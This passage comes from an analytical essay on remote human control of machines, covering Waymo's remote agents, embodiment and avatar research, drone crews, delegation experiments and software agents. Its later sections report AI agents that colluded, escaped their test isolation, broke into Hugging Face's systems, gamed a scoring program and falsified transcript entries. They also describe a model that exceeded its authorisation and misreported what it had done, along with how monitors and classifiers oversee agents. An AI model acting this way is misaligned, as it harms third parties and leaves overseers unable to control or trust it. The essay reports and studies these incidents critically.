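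Waymo's system avoids the first of Bainbridge's problems because its agents do not have to watch cars that are driving normally. They also get plenty of practice with ordinary requests. But they have no picture of the scene when a request arrives. Bainbridge's plant operators could spend a quarter of an hour building one, whereas Waymo's agents answer within seconds. The agents can rewind the video, but this helps only if they take the time to do it.

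Endsley and Kiris studied people who had at least been following the task, so their results do not apply directly to agents who join halfway through. Unlike an aircraft, a robotaxi can also stay still while the agent thinks. Even so, the experiment suggests that people can see the relevant facts and still not understand them, which may be what happened with the school bus.

Short requests look better under the fan-out formula because halving the time an agent spends on each one nearly doubles the number of cars the agent can serve. A yes-or-no question is quick to answer, but it gives the agent little reason to study the rest of the scene. An agent who spent two minutes understanding each request might make fewer mistakes, but Waymo would need four times as many agents as it would if each request took 30 seconds. The company could instead limit short questions to cases where a mistake would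 do little harm, and have two agents check anything involving a school bus.

### What the agent contributes

During the blackout, cars stood in the road because people did not answer quickly enough. Defenders of the extension view can cite this dependence on people, but a machine can also depend on people who act as its extensions. Licklider's "humanly extended machine" better describes a Waymo car and its agent. The extension view fits the managers, who can instruct the whole fleet or suspend the service while the cars are running.

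On the presence view, Tesla's remote drivers are present through their cars, at least for the few metres they drive. A Waymo agent also sees the street through a car's cameras, but only for seconds before moving to another street. If being present means choosing the movement and being able to stop it, the agent who answered "No" to a question about a bus was hardly present in Austin, yet that answer helped send the car past the bus. People can therefore seriously affect what a distant machine does without being present through it, and who should be held responsible for that effect is a separate question.

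Motional's figures and Waymo's new way of handling outages give some support to the view that remote assistance is a temporary stage, because both companies found ways to eliminate requests that people used to answer. To show that the whole job is shrinking, a company would have to publish its agent-hours per million miles over several years. Waymo used about 2,900 agent-hours per million miles, based on the February figures. If that fell to 290 without the cars causing more obstructions or violations, remote agents would be disappearing from ordinary driving.

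The remaining work would probably be harder on average. Agents would get fewer questions about cones but would still deal with crashes, police officers and passengers who will not wake up. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an agent called 911 and then directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. A company that staffed only for the average hour would have too few agents for a blackout, and they would have had less practice than those on duty in December 2025.

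## What changes when people act through a proxy

A Waymo agent who answers a query from a car has little reason to feel that the car is part of their own body. An operator in a headset, whose arms move a robot's arms, may feel that the robot is part of theirs. Psychologists have studied what causes this feeling and whether it makes operators better at their work. They have also studied whether people behave differently when they take on another body, act from far away or leave instructions for a machine to carry out later. Some of these experiments suggest that acting through a machine can change a person, though arguments about who is acting usually assume that it doesn't.

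### The rubber hand

In 1998 the psychologists Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen asked ten people to rest their left arm on a table, out of sight behind a screen. Each person looked at a life-sized rubber hand while the experimenters stroked it and the hidden hand in sync with two small paintbrushes. After ten minutes, the participants reported feeling the visible brush on the rubber hand. When describing the experience in their own words, eight of the ten spoke of the rubber hand as theirs.

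In a second experiment, participants closed their eyes and slid their right index finger along the underside of the table until they thought it was level with the left one. After the stroking, they missed in the direction of the rubber hand. The longer they said the illusion had lasted, the further they missed.

The usual explanation is that the brain has to infer which visible objects belong to the body. It combines sight, touch and proprioception (the sense of where one's limbs are), giving more weight to the more reliable senses. If a person repeatedly sees and feels a brushstroke at the same moment, both sensations are more likely to come from one hand than to coincide by chance. Sight is usually the more precise sense, so the person's own hand seems to be where the rubber one lies.

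*Toward Enhanced Teleoperation Through Embodiment* (Toet, Kuling and colleagues, 2020) reviews research showing that the effect extends well beyond rubber hands. People have felt ownership of stuffed washing gloves, very long arms, a six-fingered virtual hand and whole mannequins. They can also feel it without brushstrokes, just by watching a virtual body or a robot closely copy their movements. Seeing the body from a first-person viewpoint is the strongest cue. A humanoid could therefore come to feel like its operator's body even if it provides no touch feedback.

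The illusion does not usually occur with a plain wooden stick or a hand in an impossible position, and about 30% of people do not feel it at all.

Many laboratories have replicated the basic result that people report a stronger illusion when the strokes are in time than when they are out of step, but what these reports measure is less clear. Falcone (2026), in *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator*, notes that expectation and suggestion affect questionnaire answers. Researchers also measure how far people misjudge the position of their hand, or how much they sweat when somebody threatens the artificial one, but these measures do not always agree with the questionnaires or with each other.

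### Ownership, agency and location

Researchers usually divide the sense of embodiment into three feelings.

- Ownership is the feeling that an artificial body or limb is one's own. An operator with a strong sense of ownership might flinch when a door closes on the robot's fingers.
- Agency is the feeling of causing its movements.
- Self-location is the feeling of being where it is, which is close to telepresence.

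The senses of self-location, ownership and agency often occur together, but a person can have one without the others. Someone who watches a virtual body from behind may feel that they have moved towards it without feeling that it is theirs. An operator with a good joystick may have a strong sense of agency over an industrial gripper that never feels like their hand.

Operators can also feel that a robot's arm is their own when a delay makes them steer it badly. Toet and colleagues report that the senses of ownership and agency can persist despite a delay of up to about 350 milliseconds between making a movement and seeing it, but people's movements get worse above about 75 milliseconds.

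### Does embodiment improve performance?

Toet and colleagues proposed that operators would work more dexterously if the robot felt like their own body. Their best evidence came from artificial hands. People whose prostheses sent touch signals to their nerves felt more strongly that the hands were their own and handled objects better. For remotely operated robots, their review found no direct evidence linking embodiment to performance.

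In the summary of *Toward Standard Guidelines to Design the Sense of Embodiment in Teleoperation Applications*, Falcone, Englebienne and colleagues write that researchers have demonstrated that strong embodiment can improve performance, but later in the review they call this assumption "not always correct". Their example is an operator moving heavy objects in a factory, who may do better with a joystick and a gripper than with a sensor glove and a humanoid hand.

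Most of the evidence is hard to interpret because changes that make a robot feel more like the operator's body also tend to make it easier to use. If engineers halve the delay on a robot arm, operators will probably feel more embodied and work faster, but the shorter delay could explain both. Giving the arm a human-looking skin, by contrast, might increase embodiment without making anyone faster.

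In *The impact of spatiotemporal calibration on sense of embodiment and task performance* (2024), Falcone and Taylor delayed what people saw of their own movements and shifted where those movements appeared, then measured embodiment and performance. They concluded only that embodiment had a "potential direct influence" on performance.

Comparisons between headsets and monitors have the same weakness. In *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Systems with Enhanced Transparency* (2025), people operating a very large robot took about 25 seconds to complete a task with a headset and 45 with a monitor. Their ratings of self-location were also about two-fifths lower with the monitor. But only the headset let them look around by turning their heads, and a fixed view had also slowed people down in NimbRo's study. The better view, rather than embodiment, could therefore explain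 the faster work.

*The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation* reports the opposite result for a wheeled robot with arms. On a long task with several stages, operators took longer and found the work more demanding with a headset than with a screen.

A cleaner experiment would keep the view, delay and controls the same and change only something that affects embodiment, such as the look of the robot's arm. If people worked better with the arm that felt like theirs, embodiment would be a likely cause. The closest result that Toet and colleagues cite comes from virtual reality, where people reacted faster when they felt more ownership of a virtual arm. That simple reaction task involved much less than picking up a cup with a robot.

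*Sense of Embodiment Supports Motor Learning and Adaptation in Tele-Robotics* (Falcone, Lieftink and colleagues, 2024) concludes from two user studies that embodiment may matter more for learning than for speed.

Falcone's 2026 paper proposes a controller that would adjust a device during use, estimating the operator's sense of embodiment from signs such as gaze and pupil size. In a simulation, average embodiment rose from 0.76 with the best fixed setting to 1.66, on a scale from 0 to 2. The operators were computer models, so this does not show that the method works on people. When a controller's only goal was to reduce the mismatch between what operators expected and what they received, it withheld feedback, because operators who received none could not be surprised.

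Embodiment is linked to better performance in some tasks, but nobody has yet clearly shown that it causes the improvement. It also isn't necessary for useful work. Henry Evans shaved with a robot by clicking on a screen, which is nothing like moving his own arm.

### How an avatar's looks affect its user

A body that feels like one's own may also influence how one behaves. Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson of Stanford University called this the Proteus effect, after the shape-changing Greek god, and published two experiments on it in 2007.

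In the first experiment, 32 students wore a headset and saw themselves in a virtual mirror with either an attractive or an unattractive face. They then met a research assistant in the virtual room. The assistant could not see which face the student had, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the student. Students with attractive faces walked to within 0.98 metres of the assistant on average, compared with 1.74 metres for the others. They also revealed more about themselves.

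In the second experiment, 50 students each used an avatar that was 10 centimetres taller than the assistant's, 10 centimetres shorter, or the same height. The student and the assistant took turns proposing how to split $100. By their second turn, students with tall avatars proposed to keep about $61, and those with short avatars about $52. Finally, the assistant proposed to keep $75 and give the student $25. Of the students with short avatars, 72% accepted, compared with 31% of those with avatars of equal height and 38% of those with tall avatars. On this measure, short avatars made students more willing to accept an unequal split, but tall avatars made them no less willing than avatars of equal height.

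With about 17 students in each group, one student's change of mind would have moved that group's percentage by about six points, so later work is more informative about the size of the effect. In 2020 Rabindra Ratan and colleagues combined 46 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.22 to 0.26 between an avatar's characteristics and its user's behaviour. At a correlation of 0.24, a randomly chosen person with a tall avatar would drive a harder bargain than a randomly chosen person without one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if height had no effect. A later meta-analysis by David Beyea and colleagues found stronger effects in virtual reality than on ordinary screens.

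The evidence for some versions of the effect is less consistent. In 2009 Victoria Groom and colleagues found that people who used a Black avatar in a virtual job interview showed more unconscious preference for white people afterwards than those who used a white one. Four years later Tabitha Peck and colleagues found that white women who spent about 12 minutes in a dark-skinned virtual body showed less of this preference afterwards. The results may differ because being judged in an interview brought stereotypes to mind.

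Another experiment, from 2018, found that young men did better on a planning puzzle after occupying a virtual body that looked like Albert Einstein, especially if they had low self-esteem. In 2020, Martin Kocur and colleagues tested pairs of men on the same kind of puzzle and traced the difference in performance to whether a man's partner saw him as Einstein.

The general effect is thus fairly well replicated but modest, and designers cannot count on any particular avatar to produce it. Small experiments that find no effect are also less likely to be published, so the true average may be lower than the average estimated in the meta-analyses.

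There is much less evidence about physical robots. Toet and colleagues report that operators of a humanlike android spoke slowly to match its lip movements and copied its small motions. They were adapting to the machine's limits, which is different from taking on the character its appearance suggests.

### Tool, self or companion

People do not always identify with the figure they control. Jaime Banks interviewed players of the online game *World of Warcraft* and found four kinds of relationship with an avatar. She and Nicholas Bowman applied these categories to robots in *The [Object, Me, Symbiote, Other] in the Machine*.

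- To some players the avatar is an object, a tool for winning the game.
- To others it is "me", an extension of their own identity.
- In a symbiotic relationship, the player's identity and the avatar's blend or take turns, and each influences the other.
- Some players treat the avatar as another person, with its own motives and history.

Players who see an avatar as an object feel the most control over it and the least closeness to it, while the reverse is true of those who see it as another person. Two researchers proposed a questionnaire to find out whether robot operators differ in the same way, but said it still needed testing.

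The first two relationships resemble the extension view and the presence view, which suggests that both views describe how some operators feel. But operators' feelings don't reliably show who did what. Bowman and Banks cite an experiment in which operators felt guilt and shame when their robot used offensive language that a third party had added. An operator who regards a robot purely as a tool might feel less guilt about words they chose themselves.

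### Drone crews

Armed drone crews control their weapons live from thousands of miles away. In *On Killing* (1995), the former US Army officer Dave Grossman argued that people find it easier to kill the further they are from the victim. Drone crews fit this argument poorly, because their cameras show them the victim up close. A crew may watch a man for days, see him with his family, fire a missile and then stay to count the bodies. A bomber pilot is nearer to the target but usually sees much less of it.

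Some drone crew members suffer psychologically from their work. In a 2014 study of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found that 4.3% had symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder. They cited rates of 10 to 18% among troops returning from deployment. Operators who worked longer hours or had spent more than two years in the job were at greater risk, so killing is not the only source of strain.

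In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age and previous deployments, they found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups. Distance protects drone pilots from enemy fire, but it did not appear to make them less likely than other pilots to suffer psychological harm. The study may have missed cases, because pilots who report a mental health problem risk losing permission to fly.

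These studies measured distress and do not show whether distance makes the decision to fire easier. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues came closer to testing that in 2017, when they let people operate a machine that supposedly killed ladybirds. Participants chose to kill more when they operated it from another room over a video link than when they sat beside it. Insects are a poor substitute for human beings, but the result is in the direction Grossman would expect.

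Distance might therefore make it easier to act without sparing people the distress afterwards.

### Instructing a machine beforehand

A drone crew can see what is happening and change their minds, whereas someone who programs a machine in advance has to choose before the situation arises. Several experiments have found that choosing in advance can make people more considerate.

Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch published five such experiments in 2019, with 1,225 participants in all. Participants imagined travelling in a car and had to decide whether to turn on the air conditioning, which would make them more comfortable but harm the environment for everyone. Some made the choice as drivers, while others programmed an autonomous car to make it for them. Those who programmed the car cooperated more often by leaving the air conditioning off.

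The researchers concluded that programming made the immediate reward less noticeable, so people thought more about the common good. People programming a car think about what cars should do, not about being hot now as they would while driving. The effect also appeared in a task unrelated to cars, but all five experiments came from the same team and used artificial choices.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a similar result from a game in which players contribute to a shared fund and may all lose their money if it falls short. But it also describes an earlier experiment in which people could choose a human agent to decide how much to give away on their behalf. They tended to pick the agents who gave least, so delegation does not make people generous if it also lets them be selfish discreetly.

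### Delegating a lie

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how much the form of the instruction matters. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number reported, so they could earn more by reporting a higher number than they saw. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it.

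| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports, from honest to always six | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

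The first study had 597 participants, who had to use the method the researchers assigned. The second had 801 and let people in the delegation groups choose whether to delegate. The results among those who chose to delegate were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can avoid telling the machine exactly how to cheat. A participant who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has spelled out a lie, while one who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a preference. But 25% of those who wrote explicit rules also cheated, compared with 5% of those who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Delegating the report seems to make some difference even when the instruction is explicit.

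The gap between 95% and 15% probably exaggerates how many people set out to cheat. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the honest end counted as honest, so someone who picked a setting at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Random choices are unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

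In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, both for a human agent and for a language model. They were not noticeably more likely to ask the model to cheat than to ask the human. But among 975 people who acted as agents, about half refused to carry out instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models almost always obeyed.

The team then repeated the study with taxes. Participants earned money and had to declare it, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. This time, participants intended machines to declare slightly less of the income than human agents, 82.9% against 85.0%. Across the two tasks, human agents followed roughly 25 to 40% of the instructions for full cheating, and the models followed roughly 60 to 95%.

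The four models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced them, so these rates may not apply to newer models. A general reminder about honesty had little effect on three of the four in the die-roll task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions worked best, but someone would have to write one for every task.

De Melo and colleagues found that people behaved better when they instructed a machine, while Köbis and colleagues found that they behaved worse. The results are compatible because the tasks differed. The car programmers faced a clear choice between their own comfort and other people's interests, with no vague setting that would let them avoid it. The die-rollers could profit without a visible victim, and the dial let them avoid thinking about the method. How deciding in advance affects conduct depends a lot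 on whether the person has to say what the machine should do.

The studies also show that replacing a human operator with software removes a person who might refuse to do wrong. If the owner of a household robot asks a remote operator to search a flatmate's desk, the operator may refuse. Whether software refuses depends on how its developers built it. The temporary-stage view, which treats operators as a source of skills that machines lack, leaves out this willingness to refuse.

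### How people treat someone who arrives as a robot

Using a proxy can also change how others behave. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people played games in which a language model sometimes made their partner's decisions. Participants did not punish partners for delegating; they were about as generous when they knew the partner had chosen to hand over a decision as when the model had taken over at random. When delegation was hidden, participants handed over about 41% of their own decisions and expected others to do the same.

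A robot's body also affects how people see its operator. Irene Rae, Leila Takayama and Bilge Mutlu found in 2013 that people were less persuaded by a remote leader whose telepresence robot was shorter than they were. But other experiments that Bowman and Banks cite found that people could judge an operator's personality accurately when a robot reproduced the operator's gestures and expressions.

The android Yui was built to convey more of the person operating it. It is 1.2 metres tall, with silicone skin and 15 motors in its face, and it copies its operator's expressions, gaze, and head and arm movements. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (Shinkawa, Nakajima and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials outside the laboratory.

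In the first, two Yuis said goodbye to visitors at Expo 2025 in Osaka. They ran for a total of about 1,131 hours over 113 days, with stops for rain, breakdowns and repairs. Visitors came up to the androids, talked to them and took photographs. An operator sometimes controlled Yui, and at other times it played back recorded behaviour. The deployment is therefore evidence that the machine was durable and attracted interest, but not that visitors felt they had met a person.

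In the second trial, pupils aged eight and nine in Tokyo spoke through Yui to pupils in Kanazawa. They used a webcam instead of a headset, so Yui copied the movements of their faces and heads but not their bodies, which confused some of them. One child was amazed that Yui could "move on my behalf".

In the third trial, researchers asked visitors at an event in Kanazawa to talk in pairs for about two minutes, one speaking through the android Yui and the other standing in front of it. They analysed answers from 52 operators and 49 people who met the android.

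| | Operators | People who met Yui |
|---|---|---|
| Felt the other person was in the same space | 69% | 88% |
| Rated the experience as good compared with a video call | 56% | 69% |
| Rated it as bad compared with a video call | 31% | 6% |
| Would like to use such an avatar | 90% | 84% |

The people facing Yui had a better experience than its operators. They saw a humanlike figure in front of them, while the operators saw the room through cameras and could not always make the android do what they wanted. Apparently, it is easier for a surrogate to give other people the sense that its operator is present than to give the operator the sense of being there.

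The figures are probably too favourable. Everyone had chosen to attend an event about the technology, nobody made an actual video call for comparison, and the researchers left out 15 people whose android malfunctioned. Two minutes is also too short for the novelty to wear off. Among people who met Yui, 21% of strangers gave the top rating for feeling the other person's presence, compared with 9% of acquaintances. Perhaps acquaintances notice more of what is missing because they already know the person.

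In *Alter-Art*, Park, Bordini and colleagues (2026) asked professional artists to dance, act and paint with a robot called Alter-Ego, and found that the artists quickly developed a sense of presence in its body. A dancer who partnered the robot said they moved "together in perfect harmony", crediting the robot as a partner without mentioning its operator. These findings come from a small set of interviews conducted by the team that uses the robot.

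### The café with remote waiters

At DAWN, a café in the Nihonbashi district of Tokyo, customers know they are dealing with people. The waiters have illnesses or disabilities that make it hard for them to leave home, including amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which gradually paralyses the body. They work through robots called OriHime, which some of them control using only their eyes. They take orders and chat through small robots on the tables, and carry drinks with larger ones about as tall as Yui. The company Ory Laboratory first tried the idea in 2018 and opened the permanent café in 2021.

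OriHime has a blank white face modelled on the masks of Japanese Noh theatre. Yui's designers try to reproduce the operator's expression, while OriHime's leave the customer to imagine it from the voice. Nobody has compared the two directly, but OriHime's use in the café suggests that a surrogate can work among people without looking human, as long as they know a person is operating it.

In 2023 Giulia Barbareschi and colleagues reported on a trial in which waiters controlled more than one robot at a time. A waiter could greet customers through one robot, bring their order through another and continue the same conversation through both. The waiters said this gave them more control over how they looked after a customer. The evidence came from interviews, customer surveys and videos in a single café that customers had chosen to visit, so it cannot show how disabled workers would fare operating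 robots in an ordinary shop.

The presence view fits these waiters better than it fits most operators. Customers talk to a particular person, and that person can be in two parts of the room at once. The temporary-stage view fits them badly because, although software could take a coffee order today, replacing the waiters would defeat the purpose of the café, which is to give people who cannot leave home a job and some company.

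## Whether software agents still fit the model

The extension view is hardest to apply to machines that work for hours and choose their own steps, as software agents do. An agent is a program, built on an AI model, that can plan, use software tools and carry out a task in many steps.

The user gives the agent a goal in ordinary language. The model generates an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and the computer carries it out and returns the result. The model uses each result to generate the next action until it stops. Goertz's operators had to watch the result of each movement and make the next one by hand, whereas an agent's user doesn't have to be present while it works.

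### Approving actions or reviewing results

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out why her website's payment page is slow and fix it. The agent could wait for her approval before every action, which would put her in the loop, at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Or she could set the goal, go to lunch and review the changes afterwards, which is a loose form of supervisory control with nobody on the loop while she is away.

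If she approves each action, she can stop the agent before it deletes her customer records. But reading 200 actions at 15 seconds each would take her 50 minutes, and she might not understand many of them. Reviewing the result is quicker, but any damage will already be done, and she may have to rely on the agent's summary of what it did.

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most subscribers to Claude Code, its programming agent, according to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026). In this mode a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, approves most of the agent's actions in place of the user.

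There are few public figures on how often users read what they approve, so it is hard to tell how much protection this change removed. The classifier may be safer than users who pressed "approve" without looking, but any who read carefully knew what they wanted and could check requests against it.

Reviewing results also takes time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as its AI model, Claude, writes more of the code.

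Anthropic could not realistically have people approve every action. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at a time on the company's most-used internal platform in August, and that Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Reviewing each of those decisions for five seconds would take about 8,700 people working full-time.

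An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of the most serious cases. Employees also supervise agents in their own work, so those 50 cases are only part of the human oversight.

### How much agents do alone

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

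By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured.

Defenders of the extension view can point out that people still supervise all of this work. But the absence of full autonomy (AL5) does not show how much people do once they have assigned a task. To reach AL5, an AI would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person. An agent that worked alone for a week on a task someone had assigned would fall short.

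OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that its researchers gave to agents and that would take a person four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks. OpenAI concluded that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

A researcher who intervened may have been rescuing a failing agent, or may only have had a new idea. In the remaining successful tasks, nobody intervened between the instruction and the result. OpenAI also used a program to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out uncertain cases, so the figure is approximate.

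High-level planning still made up very little of what OpenAI's agents produced, and the company says people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. This supports the historical claim that people have always been needed to make machines useful. But Claude's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months also supports the view that this need is a temporary stage, because people are handing over more of the work between setting a goal and getting a result.

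Both companies sell agents and produced these figures themselves. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, which may allow them to check its measurements.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into an assigned program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, and none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them.

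Agents that were stuck found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, 97 cited information about the scoring program, or access to it, as a reason.

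Many agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but concluded that the scoring program would check how they got it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

While working out what to do, one agent wrote in its transcript, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task, though they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. A few agents refused to take part. Others raised ethical doubts and carried on, including one that wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None of the agents in the transcripts tried to alert a human.

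OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and publicly claimed responsibility the next day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and admitted that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, not run its usual monitors, and missed early signs. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

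Wijk and colleagues spent six days investigating at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models. There was too much material for people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the incident, and they acknowledged that they would have struggled to tell if its analysis was misleading. The number of agents involved is therefore more certain than the classification of their reasons.

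### Whose goal was it?

Soon after the attack, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued in line with the extension view. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. He thought describing the agents as acting on their own drew attention away from OpenAI. A critic named Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, accused the company of isolating its models badly and failing to watch them closely enough to shut them down.

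OpenAI's later tests support this criticism, because the settings people chose strongly affected how the models behaved. When the company ran models with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, they became over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test.

Cools also said that the AI had followed specific instructions. The August reports weaken that claim, because OpenAI had asked the agents to attack the test programs, not another company. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that, as far as anyone could tell, the AI "did this hack all by itself".

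A critic of the extension view can add that an instrument does not pursue what its user has forbidden. OpenAI's account describes limits on what the agents could reach and what they were asked to attack, but quotes no explicit ban on attacking Hugging Face. A defender could therefore blame a badly worded request. But the agents treated the attack as unauthorised in their own text, so the failure was not simply a misunderstanding.

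A better reply for a defender of the model is that the attack was a bad way to pursue a human goal. OpenAI wanted the agents to pass the test, and the agents looked for a way to do it. A delivery robot that cuts across a flower bed is still delivering its owner's parcel. The earlier experiments on delegation and cheating also showed that setting a goal without stating a method can leave room for dishonesty.

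Some agents' goals no longer had much to do with the test they had been given. One agent paused because its task covered only the test program. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn something. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent, which was doing the supervisor's job of setting goals for other machines.

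These goals also had human causes, so Bryson could still say that they came from people. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training models to work together. During training, it had also unintentionally rewarded some models for probing systems beyond the limits of their tasks. But an agent that sacrificed its own test for the group is a counterexample to the stricter version of the conceptual claim, which requires a person to recognise the goal as theirs.

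### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The Hugging Face attack happened during an unusual test with reduced safeguards and some impossible tasks. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to ordinary users in October 2026, but announced in late September that it had shelved the model.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes exceeded its authorisation without checking back, and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

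For the shop owner who reviews her agent's work after lunch, an inaccurate summary could be worse than a single unauthorised action, because she may never learn about the action. To find out, she would have to check the website's records herself, which would use up much of the time the agent had saved her.

Press coverage gives no figures for how often these failures occurred, so the case shows that OpenAI considered them serious, but not that they were common. OpenAI also withdrew the model before the public could use it, so people still controlled the machine at the level of the company.

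The problem does not steadily disappear as models improve. OpenAI said in its safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two evaluations may have measured different behaviour, so both findings could be correct.

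Users also want agents to persist, which is part of the difficulty. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it keep working when it meets obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

### What is missing from the loop

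In teleoperation, the operator keeps watching the machine and can correct it quickly, and the machine has no purpose that could conflict with the operator's. OpenAI had none of these advantages in July.

OpenAI had records of what its agents did and could have watched them more closely. It calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But monitoring helps only if the records are accurate. The metal tapes in Goertz's manipulator could not have given a false indication of what the tongs were touching, whereas some agents had learned to falsify parts of their records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. These were small tests, aimed mostly at the scoring program rather than at people.

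OpenAI was very late to correct its agents. The main attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July. In between, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. The eight-day delay was far longer than a signal takes to arrive from Mars, even though the agents were running on computers OpenAI could shut down.

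OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Even with better monitoring, people can be slow to act. On 20 September a monitor raised an alert 15 minutes after an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions. The company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

The lack of a shared purpose is the more serious problem for the extension view. OpenAI ran the test to find out what its models could do, and an agent that cheats makes the result useless for that purpose. A Mars rover also works without live supervision or quick correction, but it still fits the view well because it stops when it has finished its instructions. The July agents kept going even though they could not carry out their instructions.

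OpenAI is now training its models to recognise broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop safely. If that works, an agent could run for days and still be its user's instrument, as a rover is. If it fails, users will need to watch their agents more closely and lose much of the benefit of leaving them to work alone.

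## Who answers for what the machine does

If a machine is an extension of its operator, its acts are the operator's, and the operator should answer for them. This reasoning works well for Goertz's manipulator, because an operator who crushes a flask with the tongs felt the glass resist and could have stopped.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, bases responsibility on control. People are responsible only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have alternatives. A maker transfers control of a machine to its operator through a manual that lists what the machine will do in normal use. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that.

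A person can choose a machine's every movement and still not be responsible for what it does. Matthias imagines a NASA technician driving a Mars rover from Earth during a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. The rover falls into a hole that the technician could not have seen. Matthias thinks nobody is to blame and society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents.

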